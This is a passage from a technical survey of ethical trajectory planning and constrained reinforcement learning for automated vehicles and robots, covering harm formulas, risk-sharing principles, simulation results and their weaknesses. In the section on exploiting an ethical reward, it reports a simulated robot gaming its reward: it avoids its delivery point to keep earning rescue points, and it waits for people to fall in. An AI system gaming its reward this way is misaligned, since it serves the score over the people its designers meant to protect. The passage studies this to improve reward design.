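| High cost for the centre line, lower cost for the shoulder | Passes on the shoulder |

A car that treated double solid lines as a hard constraint would have to follow a slow cyclist until the lines ended or the cyclist turned off.

The Stanford group has also tried related methods on a real vehicle. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, tested speed control near a pedestrian crossing on a closed course. The car cannot observe whether a pedestrian intends to cross, so it keeps an estimate of the probability that they do and adjusts its acceleration accordingly.

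### The four steps of a planner that distributes risk

Gerdes and Thornton avoided estimating injuries. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, made such estimates the centre of their design. For every candidate path, their planner calculates the risk to each road user, and it then tries to distribute that risk fairly. They present it as the first ethical planning algorithm in line with the European expert group's 20 recommendations. It has four steps:

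1. Generate many candidate paths by varying the car's sideways position and its target speed, and calculate each road user's risk on each path.
2. Sort the paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
3. Take the best level that contains any paths, and calculate an ethical cost for each path in it.
4. Drive the path with the lowest cost for one time step, then start again.

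The levels work much like ranked soft constraints, because the planner always selects a path. If no path is valid, it ignores comfort and progress and selects one based on risk alone.

Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), describes the calculations in more detail. Each path covers two seconds. A neural network called Wale-Net predicts every other road user's most likely position at each tenth of a second, with a bell-shaped spread of probability around it. The collision probability is the part of that spread within the space the car will occupy.

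The planner multiplies this probability by the estimated harm. It takes the highest value along the path as the road user's risk, because adding up the values for successive moments would count the same possible collision many times.

### Estimating harm

The harm to a road user depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes their velocity:

`Δv = m_other / (m_own + m_other) · √(v_own² + v_other² − 2 · v_own · v_other · cos α)`

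`H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))`

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. The harm H is the probability of an injury of grade three or higher on a standard medical scale. Geisslinger and his colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The constant c_area depends on which part of a vehicle is hit.

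If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 9.5 m/s and the car's by about 0.5 m/s. The formula therefore assigns far more harm to the pedestrian, even before it accounts for their lack of protection.

The model leaves out age, gender and property damage, in keeping with the German code and similar guidelines. The crash data still introduced a bias. In the records, a blow to the driver's side does more harm than the same blow to the other side, because the driver's seat is always occupied and the passenger seat often is not. A planner that used the raw figures would have steered collisions towards front-seat passengers. Geisslinger and his colleagues prevented this by making the formula symmetrical.

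They also declined to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, so two crashes with the same chance of a grade-three injury can count equally even if one is more likely to kill.

### A limit on risk

The maximum acceptable risk prevents some manoeuvres without a specific rule against them. Geisslinger simulated a car behind a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming lorry traffic. The car overtook when there was no limit, because the penalty for driving slowly outweighed the risk, but it stayed behind the scooter when the limit was set at 10⁻⁷.

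This only works if the planner plans far enough ahead. With a horizon of one second instead of two, the planner could not assess the overtaking manoeuvre properly, and the car could pull out before the danger was detected.

A car with a risk limit of zero could not drive at all, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable in exchange for mobility. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023) makes a first attempt to derive a limit by comparing automated cars with other means of transport, taking into account how ethical and psychological factors affect public acceptance.

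### Principles for sharing risk

The limit is one of the planner's five principles. The other four are terms in the cost function, which reinforcement-learning researchers have since reused. The table shows the calculation for n road users with risks R₁ to Rₙ.

| Principle | Calculation | Weakness if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest overall risk ("Bayes") | Average of all the risks | Can load the risk onto one person |
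| Equality | Average difference between any two people's risks | Can prefer high risks for everyone |
| Priority for the worst-off ("maximin") | Largest possible harm, whatever its probability, raised to a power γ | Can accept likely harm to avoid unlikely, slightly worse harm |
| Responsibility | Subtracts part of the risk of people who create the danger | Says nothing about how to treat people who did not |

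Geisslinger combines the principles because each one gives unacceptable answers in some situations. For example, a planner using only maximin would injure two people for certain, with harms of 0.6 and 0.5, to avoid giving each of them a 50% chance of a harm of 1. When the principles are combined, the result depends on their weights.

Suppose three people face these risks on two paths:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average risk | Average difference |
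|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Path B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

If the average risk has a weight of 1, equality has a weight of w, and the other terms are ignored, path A costs `0.04 + 0.06w` and path B costs `0.05`. The planner takes path A if w is below one sixth and path B if it is above. Path B halves the risk of the person in most danger, but it makes the other two five times as likely to suffer the same harm and raises the average risk by a quarter.

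A standard philosophical objection to equality as an aim in itself, the levelling-down objection, is that a situation can become more equal because some people lose and nobody gains. The planner's cost function is open to this objection. Suppose two people have risks of 0.02 and 0.10. With equal weights, the cost is `0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14`. If another path raises the first person's risk to 0.10 and leaves the second person's unchanged, the cost falls to 0.10, so the planner would choose that path even though it helps nobody.

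With two people, the planner can choose a path that is worse for someone and better for no one whenever the equality weight is more than half the weight on average risk. Geisslinger and his colleagues used equal weights in their first comparison. A designer who wants to keep the equality term can avoid the problem by discarding such paths first.

### Reducing the weight of responsible people

The responsibility principle gives less weight to the risk faced by people who create danger. Geisslinger and his colleagues argue that this is fair and discourages abuse, such as stepping in front of an automated car because it is sure to brake. The planner calculates the area that each road user can physically and legally reach. If a possible collision lies outside that area because the person would have to break a traffic rule to get there, that person is responsible for avoiding it. Drivers also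 carry a small responsibility based on their vehicle's mass, because heavy vehicles create more danger.

Each person receives a responsibility value r from 0 to just under 1. Geisslinger and his colleagues leave the exact values to future research and accept that a planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for their life.

The formula in their 2022 preprint contains a mistake. It divides the sum of the risks by the number of road users n, but subtracts the responsibility term without dividing it. A person with risk R then contributes

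`w_B · R · (1/n − r)`

to the cost, where w_B is the weight on average risk. With three road users and a responsibility of 0.5, the bracket is negative (1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6). The cost falls as this person's risk rises, so the planner has a reason to endanger them. The preprint's stated aim was the opposite, that the planner should never try to raise a responsible person's risk without any benefit.

Geisslinger's dissertation discusses this danger, which would amount to punishing people for breaking traffic rules, and divides both terms by n. The contribution becomes

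`w_B · R · (1 − r) / n`

which is never negative. The mistake did not affect the simulation results, because the experiments left responsibility out.

The correction does not remove the danger entirely, because the equality term can bring it back. If one of two people is responsible and has the lower risk, raising that person's risk makes the two more equal, and the responsibility discount makes the increase count for less. With the weights that Geisslinger eventually used (0.53 for average risk and 0.12 for equality), the planner gains by endangering the responsible person whenever r is above about 0.55. Cyclists would rarely be in this position, since they usually face the higher risk, but the driver of a heavy vehicle who breaks a rule could easily be.

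### Who should set the weights

Manufacturers have a commercial reason to favour their customers. Geisslinger and his colleagues cite research in which people wanted to ride in cars that protect their passengers whatever the consequences for others. Passengers also have an interest in being favoured, so letting each owner set the weights would not solve the problem.

Geisslinger and his colleagues do not settle what the weights should be. They say that countries, cultures and even individuals may want different weights, but also that the weights should come from a consensus among all road users. These aims conflict if each vehicle owner may choose. According to Hölzer, Paulo and Kirchmair hold that the public must decide whom to save, even if it would rather not.

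Geisslinger tried to find out what people would choose. In an online survey, respondents answered nine questions, each offering two ways of distributing risk between two strangers. In an example question, the options were:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 80% chance of harm 0.6 | No harm |
| Option B | 70% chance of harm 0.4 | 20% chance of harm 1 |

Both options have an average risk of 0.24. Option A has the milder worst case and option B spreads risk more equally, so a respondent who picks A gives more weight to maximin than to equality. Each answer excludes some combinations of weights, and after nine answers only a small range remains.

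Geisslinger excluded people who had clicked through too fast, which left 247 respondents. On average, they gave 53.5% of the weight to the lowest overall risk, 34.7% to maximin and 11.7% to equality. The three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6% of respondents, compared with about 7% for random answers, so the model describes most of their choices well.

It is much weaker evidence of what the public wants. Four fifths of the respondents were men, and most were between 20 and 30 and lived in Germany or had German nationality. They found the survey through LinkedIn or a journal article. The average hardly reflects a consensus either, since the weights respondents gave to maximin spread over about 85 percentage points.

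The survey and the planner also scale the worst harm differently. The survey scored it at its full value, while the planner raises it to a power to bring it closer to the much smaller risks found in traffic. A 35% weight on maximin therefore has a different effect in the planner than the respondents' answers implied.

Even the low average weight for equality can change which path the planner takes. It is about 0.22 times the weight on average risk. Because this is above one sixth, the planner would take path B in the example with three people if the worst possible harm were the same on both paths. Asking respondents whether they approve of that choice would be more informative than asking them for a number. Because most of the people affected are outside the car, a public authority should make the final decision and publish it with examples of this kind.

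### The comparison with a selfish planner

Geisslinger and his colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations from several countries. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which does not calculate risk. The first comparison weighted the principles equally. For his dissertation, Geisslinger repeated it with the weights from the survey and also tested each principle alone.

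Each figure below is the total estimated harm from all the simulated collisions, where 1 is the greatest possible harm to one road user. The figures for other vehicles are the totals for all other road users minus those for unprotected people.

| Planner | Own car | Unprotected people | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical, survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
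| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Lowest overall risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

The ethical planner caused 56% less harm to unprotected people than the selfish planner, but 6% more to its own car. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the automated car. However, harm in other vehicles rose by 1.07, about twice the increase for the automated car, so most of the added harm fell on other motorists, who had no say in the car's programming.

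The simplest ethical planner, which minimised overall risk, gave the lowest total harm and protected pedestrians and cyclists almost as well as the planner that also included equality and maximin. Adding those two principles reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by a further 0.08 but increased total harm by 0.31. Maximin alone was nearly as harmful as ignoring risk altogether, probably because it takes no account of how likely a collision is.

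The smaller differences may be due to chance, because the totals come from a limited number of collisions and Geisslinger gives no margins of error. In the first comparison, with equal weights, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to other road users. The large gap between these two and the standard planner is better evidence, and it suggests that calculating risk at all matters more than how the planner distributes it.

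The limit on risk also had a larger effect on total harm than the choice between the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger added it to the ethical planner at several levels:

| Maximum acceptable risk | Total harm |
|---|---|
| No limit | 15.21 |
| 10⁻³ | 14.13 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 13.32 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 12.00 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 12.73 |

The best limit reduced total harm by 3.21, roughly ten times the difference between the ethical and selfish planners. The slight rise at the strictest limit may occur because other traffic in the simulation does not react to the car and can run into it when it slows down.

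The scenarios are also much harder than ordinary driving. Many were designed to be critical, and the winning programs in a 2023 competition solved only 36% to 50% of its CommonRoad scenarios. The totals are useful for ranking the planners, but not for predicting injuries on real roads.

In a single scenario, the planners' paths usually look almost the same, and the difference appears only in the totals across scenarios. An examiner who watched a few test drives could therefore easily approve a selfish planner. Other researchers can repeat the experiment with the published software, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, which includes settings for all three main planners. Running every scenario takes about 48 hours with ten parallel processes and a graphics processor.

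### Kirchmair and Paulo's criticism

Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo responded with *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023), in the journal that had published the planner. According to the summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they argue that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly conflict in some scenarios.

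Maximin is plausibly a principle taken out of context. It comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it to judge the basic institutions of a society, where the worst-off are the people with the poorest prospects in life. The planner applies it to whoever would suffer most in a possible collision, however improbable. Rawls's arguments for the principle do not obviously carry over to this use. There is also a practical reason for doubt, because in the simulation a planner using only maximin protected pedestrians and cyclists worse than any other planner that took account of harm.

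The principles do conflict, as the three-person example shows. The planner's designers appear not to have published a reply, but Geisslinger's dissertation, submitted later in 2023, contains a partial answer. It presents the conflicts as the reason for combining the principles, so that no single one can cause a bad decision by itself. This is a reasonable case for combining them, but a weighted sum settles a conflict without giving a reason for the result. If a cyclist's family asked why the car had taken path A, the manufacturer could only point to the weights, and would then have to justify those.

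### Risk as each road user faces it

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, by Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, raises a different objection: Geisslinger's planner calculates everyone's risk from the automated car's point of view. When the car overtakes another vehicle through that vehicle's blind spot and cuts in ahead, it calculates little risk because it has tracked the vehicle throughout. But the other driver has not seen the car and may be about to change lanes.

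They argue that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each road user and in how well road users can predict each other. The first point seems mistaken, because the harm formula gives very different values for a pedestrian and a car. The second is correct, since the planner calculates the collision probability using only its own predictions.

Their own planner calculates two risks for each pair of road users. These are the car's risk, given its uncertainty about the other vehicle, and the other vehicle's risk, given how uncertain its driver probably is about the car. The planner estimates the driver's uncertainty by assuming that others expect the car to follow its planned path, with some error. Few good models of that error exist, so the team set it by hand to low, moderate or high.

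The planner has three modes:

- The egoistic mode minimises the risk from the car's point of view.
- The altruistic mode minimises the risk from the other road users' points of view.
- The collective mode minimises the average of the two.

The team ran 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 came from recorded traffic on an American motorway. Each scenario ran seven times: once in the egoistic mode, and three times in each of the other two modes, once for each level of uncertainty.

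At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective and altruistic cars waited for it to pass. In a merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise slowed down and used a larger gap further back.

Compared with the egoistic mode, the collective mode raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered that of every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on the level of uncertainty. The car lost little time. At the T-junctions, it covered about 1% less distance on average than in the egoistic mode, and in the merging scenarios with low uncertainty it covered about 2% more.

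These percentages have different baselines, so subtracting one from the other does not give the overall benefit. The study also reports total risk, which was never higher in the collective mode than in the egoistic mode at any level of uncertainty. This comparison favours the collective mode, because that mode minimises the same quantity the study uses to measure total risk. The size of the reduction in risk for other road users is more informative, because it shows how much they gain from a small increase in the car's own risk.

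The altruistic mode had the highest total risk. It exposed the car to much more danger without consistently making others safer than the collective mode did, probably because a collision involves both parties. The car's uncertainty about where another vehicle will go helps estimate the chance of a crash, but the altruistic mode ignores it. If other drivers can predict the car well, this mode estimates a low risk even when the car is close to them. In the merging scenarios with low uncertainty, the average distance to the nearest vehicle was 7.8 metres in the altruistic mode and 9.3 metres in the egoistic mode.

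At the T-junctions, the altruistic car tended to wait and covered less distance than the egoistic car, yet on average it was still closer to the nearest vehicle. Self-sacrifice is therefore not a safe default for engineers to choose, because a planner that disregards its own passengers can be worse for everyone.

The study covers junctions, merging and motorway traffic, so it gives little evidence about pedestrians and cyclists, who are the most vulnerable to serious injury. It also probably understates how much risk differs between road users, because the team limited how much the change of viewpoint affected the speeds in the calculation. They did this to keep the comparison accurate with a simple model of severity.

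Tolksdorf and colleagues found that Wale-Net, which both their planner and Geisslinger's use to predict traffic, often predicted physically impossible movements and was too confident, especially about the first moments. They replaced such predictions with a simpler model that assumes constant speed and rate of turning. The finding also bears on Geisslinger's results, because an overconfident prediction puts almost no probability on an unexpected swerve, and a limit such as 10⁻⁵ depends on those small probabilities. A path can therefore stay within the limit because the network has underestimated the danger, and the ethical cost function cannot correct this.

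## Training a policy under ethical constraints

A policy can account for effects that a motion planner looking two seconds ahead would miss, such as where a choice leads a minute later, because designers judge the policy by the total reward it collects over a whole journey. If designers know the probability and reward of each result of each action, they can calculate the best policy directly. They don't know this for a car in traffic, because nobody can write down how every other driver will respond to every manoeuvre. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023) explain in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* that designers then use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, observes the rewards and gradually improves its policy.

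The way designers model a problem can lead to harm even before they add ethical constraints. Those constraints cannot make a policy choose an action that its model lacks. Nashed and colleagues describe a power plant that sets the price of electricity and cuts off neighbourhoods when demand exceeds supply. If its designers allow only a high and a low price, customers may pay the high one when a normal price would have been enough. If they divide the area into too few neighbourhoods, some people lose power unnecessarily.

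Designers can bring ethics into the training in several ways:

- They can add a term to the reward, so that each harmful or risky event costs points.
- They can limit the expected ethical cost and let the program maximise the mission's reward within that limit. This is a constrained MDP.
- They can put a filter between the policy and the machine, which removes forbidden actions whatever the policy prefers.
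- They can keep several objectives separate, each with its own score, and settle conflicts by weights or by a fixed order. Rosen, Singh and colleagues, in *MoralityGym*, for instance, arrange norms as an ordered chain of constraints.

### A limit that holds on average

Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, D(π) its expected total ethical cost, and η the limit on that cost. The constrained problem is

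`maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η`

Training programs usually solve it in its Lagrangian form, which replaces the limit with an adjustable price λ on each unit of cost:

`max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − λ·(D(π) − η)`

The program improves the policy using the current value of λ, then raises λ if the cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below.

Suppose a delivery vehicle has two routes. Route A earns 10 with an expected harm of 0.30, and route B earns 7 with an expected harm of 0.05. The limit on expected harm is 0.10. If the vehicle takes A with probability p, its expected harm is `0.30p + 0.05(1 − p)`, which reaches the limit at p = 0.2. The best policy therefore takes A one time in five and earns `0.2·10 + 0.8·7 = 7.6` on average.

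The corresponding penalty weight is 12, where the two routes are equally good (`10 − 0.30·12 = 7 − 0.05·12 = 6.4`). At a weight of 11 the vehicle would always take A, and at 13 it would always take B. A designer who puts a fixed penalty in the reward can therefore get the mixture only at exactly 12, where the reward no longer determines the choice. The Lagrangian method has a related weakness. If training stops while the weight is slightly too low, the finished policy may always take A and cause three times the permitted harm.

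Even under the correct mixture, the people who live along route A have reason to worry, because the limit holds on average while one trip in five exceeds it threefold. The safe trips lower the average but do not protect the people exposed to the dangerous ones.

One remedy is to apply the limit to each trip. The vehicle then always takes B and earns 7. A per-trip limit becomes less restrictive if the vehicle knows more about the trip ahead. Suppose route A passes a school that is closed on half of the days, and the route's expected harm is 0.05 on those days and 0.55 on the others. The vehicle can take A when the school is closed and B when it is open. It earns 8.5 on average, more than the original mixture, and no trip has an expected harm above 0.05. With the same information, the vehicle could earn 8.8 under the average limit, but it would pass the open school on one school day in five.

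A stricter remedy limits the worst possible outcome instead of the expected one. If the 0.05 on route B represents a 1 in 20 chance of an injury with a harm of 1, a worst-case limit of 0.10 rules out B as well, so the vehicle cannot leave. Designers can choose something in between, such as a limit on the average harm in the worst tenth of trips. That average is 0.5 for route B. If the harm on route A is also either 0 or 1, the average is 1 for both A alone and the mixture. A limit of 0.5 would then allow B and exclude the other two.

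Most training programs discount rewards, giving later ones slightly less weight than earlier ones, and constrained MDPs usually discount costs in the same way. This also needs care, because convenience in calculation is a poor reason to give a later injury less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, an injury ten seconds from now counts only 37% as much as an immediate one.

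### The price of morality

*Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) proposes keeping the task and the ethics in separate modules. An MDP describes the task. A moral principle, together with the information needed to apply it, classifies each policy as moral or immoral. The program then looks for the moral policy with the highest value.

They call the loss of value the price of morality:

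`ψ = the largest difference, over all states, between V(best moral policy) and V(best policy without ethics)`

In the example with two routes, the best policy without ethical constraints earns 10. The average limit reduces this by 2.4 and the per-trip limit by 3. Sometimes no policy satisfies the principle, as with a harm limit of 0.04. Svegliato and colleagues advise designers to reconsider the system in that case, and to change the task or the ethical requirements only if they judge it safe.

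Three ethical theories can be translated into simple constraints on a policy. For divine command theory, the policy must have no chance of entering a forbidden state. For W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, neglecting a duty brings a penalty, and the expected total penalty must stay within a tolerance. For virtue ethics, the policy may take only actions that a moral exemplar took in the same state. All three constraints are linear, so standard optimisation software can find the best policy when the designers know the whole Markov decision process.

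The test simulated a car crossing a city by streets, county roads and highways. Each road had a 0.2 probability of heavy pedestrian traffic, and the car could drive at the speed limit or 10 mph above or below it. The table gives the price of morality for three journeys, as a percentage of the value of the policy without ethics.

| Requirement | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
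| Never exceed the speed limit | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Also slow down among heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Expected penalty of at most 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Expected penalty of at most 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Expected penalty of at most 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Imitate cautious drivers | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

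Without ethical constraints, the car speeds wherever it can, so the first row shows only the loss from obeying the speed limit. The second and sixth rows are identical, although one represents divine command theory and the other virtue ethics, because the forbidden states and the cautious examples leave the car with the same choices. At this level of detail, the content of a requirement affects the result more than the ethical theory it comes from.

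The tolerance has the same drawback as the average limit on harm. On a journey with a tolerance of 9, the car drove carefully on every road except the first. On that road, it sometimes broke the speed limit when there were few pedestrians, and it did not slow down when there were many. The expected penalty was within the tolerance even though all of it came from the car's behaviour towards people on one street.

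Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to make the car follow a set of moral requirements, once by editing its reward and once by defining the duties and penalties. All seven produced the best policy that met the requirements when they used duties and penalties, in 24 minutes on average. Editing the reward took them 45 minutes, and most of the resulting policies were either too aggressive or needlessly slow. The task suited the separate constraint, since one requirement allowed certain violations "at most once in expectation", which a tolerance can express directly. The results still show that even specialists find it hard to predict what a change in the reward will do.

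### EthicAR

Linear optimisation of this kind needs a complete list of states, which nobody has for real traffic. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, instead trained a driving policy called EthicAR with the Lagrangian method. They used the MetaDrive simulator and 1,300 traffic situations that Waymo, the automated-taxi company, had recorded in six American cities. The system works as follows:

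1. The policy receives the positions and speeds of the eight nearest vehicles and of up to four pedestrians and cyclists, along with the car's own state and the next two points on its route. Its neural network has a memory, so it can also use what happened in earlier moments.
2. It chooses how far to move sideways, what speed to reach and how long to take, up to two seconds. Conventional control software turns this into a smooth path and follows it.
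3. The training program estimates the risk to everyone on that path. It calculates one ethical cost from Geisslinger's harm formula and three of his principles, namely lowest overall risk, equality and maximin, with equal weights.
4. The program rewards speed, progress, comfort and arrival, and adjusts λ to keep the total ethical cost below a limit of 0.6, 0.75 or 1.0.

The third step of the cost calculation underestimates the risk of close passes. The program first checks whether the outlines of the car and the other road user overlap on their most likely paths. If they don't, it sets the collision probability to zero, even when the car would pass ten centimetres from a cyclist and a small wobble could cause a collision.

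#### Learning from rare events

Li and Okhrin noticed that the ethical cost was close to zero for most of the training, with occasional high peaks. A learner that draws its past experiences at random hardly ever sees those peaks. They therefore had the program replay an experience more often if it had predicted the reward or the cost badly:

`priority = w_r·|δ_r| + w_c·|δ_c|`

`w_r = e/(1 + e), w_c = 1/(1 + e), e = δ_r/δ_c, kept between 0.2 and 5`

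Here δ_r is the error in the predicted reward and δ_c the error in the predicted cost. The larger error gets the larger weight. If a near-collision has a reward error of 1 and a cost error of 4, then e is 0.25, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the priority is 3.4. An uneventful moment with errors of 1 and 0.05 has a priority of about 0.84, so the program can replay the near-collision about four times as often. A correction during learning keeps the program from overestimating how common near-collisions are.

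#### The comparison

To see which parts mattered, Li and Okhrin compared the full system with three variants: one without the extra replay, one without the memory, and one that had no limit and instead subtracted the ethical cost from the reward. They trained all four with the ethical cost, and separately with a selfish cost that covers only the car's own risk. They also trained a standard version with neither cost, though its reward still penalised collisions.

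All versions then drove in 75 new situations. Each cell below gives the average risk to others, followed by the average risk to the car itself.

| Version | Limit 0.6 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EthicAR, ethical | 0.071 / 0.029 | 0.088 / 0.031 | 0.099 / 0.031 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.099 / 0.041 | 0.157 / 0.044 | 0.119 / 0.025 |
| No extra replay, ethical | 0.165 / 0.049 | 0.139 / 0.039 | 0.134 / 0.043 |
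| No extra replay, selfish | 0.154 / 0.044 | 0.128 / 0.038 | 0.176 / 0.052 |
| No memory, ethical | 0.213 / 0.046 | 0.145 / 0.045 | 0.166 / 0.039 |
| No memory, selfish | 0.158 / 0.044 | 0.137 / 0.040 | 0.129 / 0.041 |

| Version without a limit | Others / own car |
|---|---|
| Ethical cost in the reward | 0.158 / 0.045 |
| Selfish cost in the reward | 0.164 / 0.040 |
| Standard | 0.398 / 0.082 |

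Training with any cost term, even one based only on the car's own risk, cut the risk to others by roughly half or more. A car that avoids collisions to protect itself also protects the people it would have hit. Geisslinger's comparison of planners was consistent with this.

How well the system learns also has a large effect on the risk to others. At the strictest limit, that risk more than doubled without the extra replay and tripled without the memory. Li and Okhrin report that, with a limit of 1.0, only the full system brought its cost under the limit during training. The Lagrangian form expresses the designer's limit but does not guarantee that the finished policy will stay within it. The ethical objective was of little use when the system could not learn it properly. In five of the six comparisons between incomplete versions, the one with the ethical cost put other people at more risk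 than its selfish counterpart.

Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the car. Their figures support this at the two stricter limits, but at a limit of 1.0 the selfish version has the lower risk to the car. The results also vary so much that small differences between versions mean little. For example, the average risk to others of 0.071 has a spread of 0.074. The comparison with putting the cost in the reward is not quite fair either, because Li and Okhrin tried three limits but only one penalty size, and a different penalty might have done better.

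Two scenes illustrate these averages. On the narrow road with dense oncoming traffic, EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist, while the other versions in that comparison tried to overtake. In another scene, the car had right of way, with a cyclist on its right and a vehicle about to turn into its path. EthicAR moved slightly left to give the cyclist room, then let the vehicle in. The standard version and the one without extra replay kept their speed and hit the vehicle.

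These results assume reliable perception. The policy receives accurate positions with no missed detections, but at a busy crossing it receives no information about the fifth person. To calculate the cost, a neural network predicts where other vehicles will go, but for pedestrians and cyclists the program takes the paths they really followed and adds random noise. It therefore scores the car's plans using information about the future that no real car has. The test's risk figures come from the same calculation, so they probably understate the danger from a pedestrian who behaves unexpectedly.

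### Filters and learned reasons

A filter can enforce a prohibition without assigning a penalty to violations, but it can also prevent a machine from doing its job. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, found this with a simulated robot that delivers parcels across a river. The robot shares narrow bridges with people and may push them into the water if it bumps into them.

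In one version of the simulation, a person stood permanently on the left of two bridges. The robot first trained without the filter and learned the shortest route, which crossed that bridge. When Dargasz switched the filter on, it blocked the robot each time it tried to step onto the bridge. In 1,000 runs the robot pushed nobody, but it also delivered no parcels. After training with the filter on, it used the bridge on the right and delivered every parcel.

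The filter was a trained network, and it failed when the person moved to the right bridge. The robot pushed the person off in 438 of 1,000 runs. Retraining only the filter ended the pushing, but the robot reached its goal in just 586 runs because it still preferred the blocked route. The policy needed retraining too. Engineers who update a filter after release may therefore have to retrain and retest the policy as well.

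In Dargasz's full design, the robot learns which duties apply as well as how to fulfil them. Its reasons are explicit rules, such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them" and "if someone is on the bridge, do not push them". A program acting as a moral judge monitors the robot and, when the robot neglects a duty, reports the duty and the reason for it. The robot then adds the corresponding rule to its list, or changes their priority if two rules conflict. One trained network handles deliveries, another handles rescues, and the filter prevents the robot from pushing people.

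Training with the judge led the robot to prioritise rescue. Someone was in the water in 631 of 1,000 runs, and the robot rescued them every time. It pushed someone off the bridge in 44 runs, exactly the runs in which it had detected a conflict between the two duties. An engineer can trace each violation to a rule and a ranking, which is hardly possible with a policy trained on a weighted sum.

However, the ranking ignores probabilities. Dargasz placed the robot in the conflict 1,000 times, with a 50% chance that walking into someone would push them into the water. When a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the robot completed 761 rescues and pushed someone in 456 times. When that chance rose to 30%, the robot, following the same ranking, completed 413 rescues and pushed someone in 450 times. Dargasz defends the ranking on the assumption that the judge does not know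 these probabilities, but a judge who saw the second result might well want to change the ranking.

The robot and the judge also applied the duties differently. The judge required the robot to stay off a bridge while anyone was on it, and to rescue first whoever had fallen in first. In training, the robot was penalised only for actually pushing someone and rewarded only for getting everyone out, so it walked up close to people on the bridge and began with the nearest person in the water. Its list of rules matched the judge's exactly, so an engineer who inspected only the rules would have missed the difference.

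### Exploiting an ethical reward

A reinforcement learner keeps whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour its designers never considered. For comparison, Dargasz trained a second robot whose reward was a weighted sum of delivering parcels, rescuing people and not pushing them. An algorithm calculated the smallest weight on the two moral objectives that would make the best-scoring policy prioritise them over delivery. This weight was 0.53 for runs that began in the usual starting state, but 3.56 for all possible states, because in the hardest one the robot has to turn back for a rescue when it is about to complete its delivery.

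This robot had better results than the one with explicit reasons. It delivered every parcel, pushed nobody, and rescued someone in all 874 runs in which a person was in the water. It had learned that it could wait a moment for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time.

The robot had also learned where people fell in. Instead of delivering its parcel, it went to the dangerous spot on the shore and waited for someone to fall. It had no means of warning anyone, so waiting there was arguably the most useful thing it could do. But the reward function gave points for rescues and none for preventing a fall, so a robot that could have blocked the person's way would have scored lower by doing so.

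A clearer case of unintended behaviour came from a simulation in which a person was in the water but in no danger of drowning. When Dargasz placed the robot next to its delivery point, it walked around that square instead of stepping onto it. Delivering the parcel ended a training run, and with it the chance of a reward for the rescue, so the robot had learned to avoid delivery for reasons unrelated to the person's welfare. The robot with explicit reasons did not do this, because its rescue network had trained in runs that ended only after the rescue.

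Small changes in the numbers could have made the reward dangerous. A push lost the robot 1 point and a rescue gained it 1, with later points discounted by 10% per step, so pushing someone in and then pulling them out left it with a small net loss. If a push had lost it only 0.5 points, a push followed by a rescue one step later would have gained it `−0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4`, giving it a reason to push people into the river. A safer reward would subtract points for every moment that anyone spends in the water, however they got there, so that a rescue would stop the loss and the robot could never gain from someone falling in.

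The weighted robot also adapted poorly to change. After Dargasz moved the dangerous spot from the shore to a bridge, a robot of this kind rescued people in only 61 of the 791 runs that called for it. It needed a new weight and complete retraining. The robot with explicit reasons also failed, rescuing people in 99 of 396 runs, but it recovered once it had a new rescue network.

### Norms written in logic

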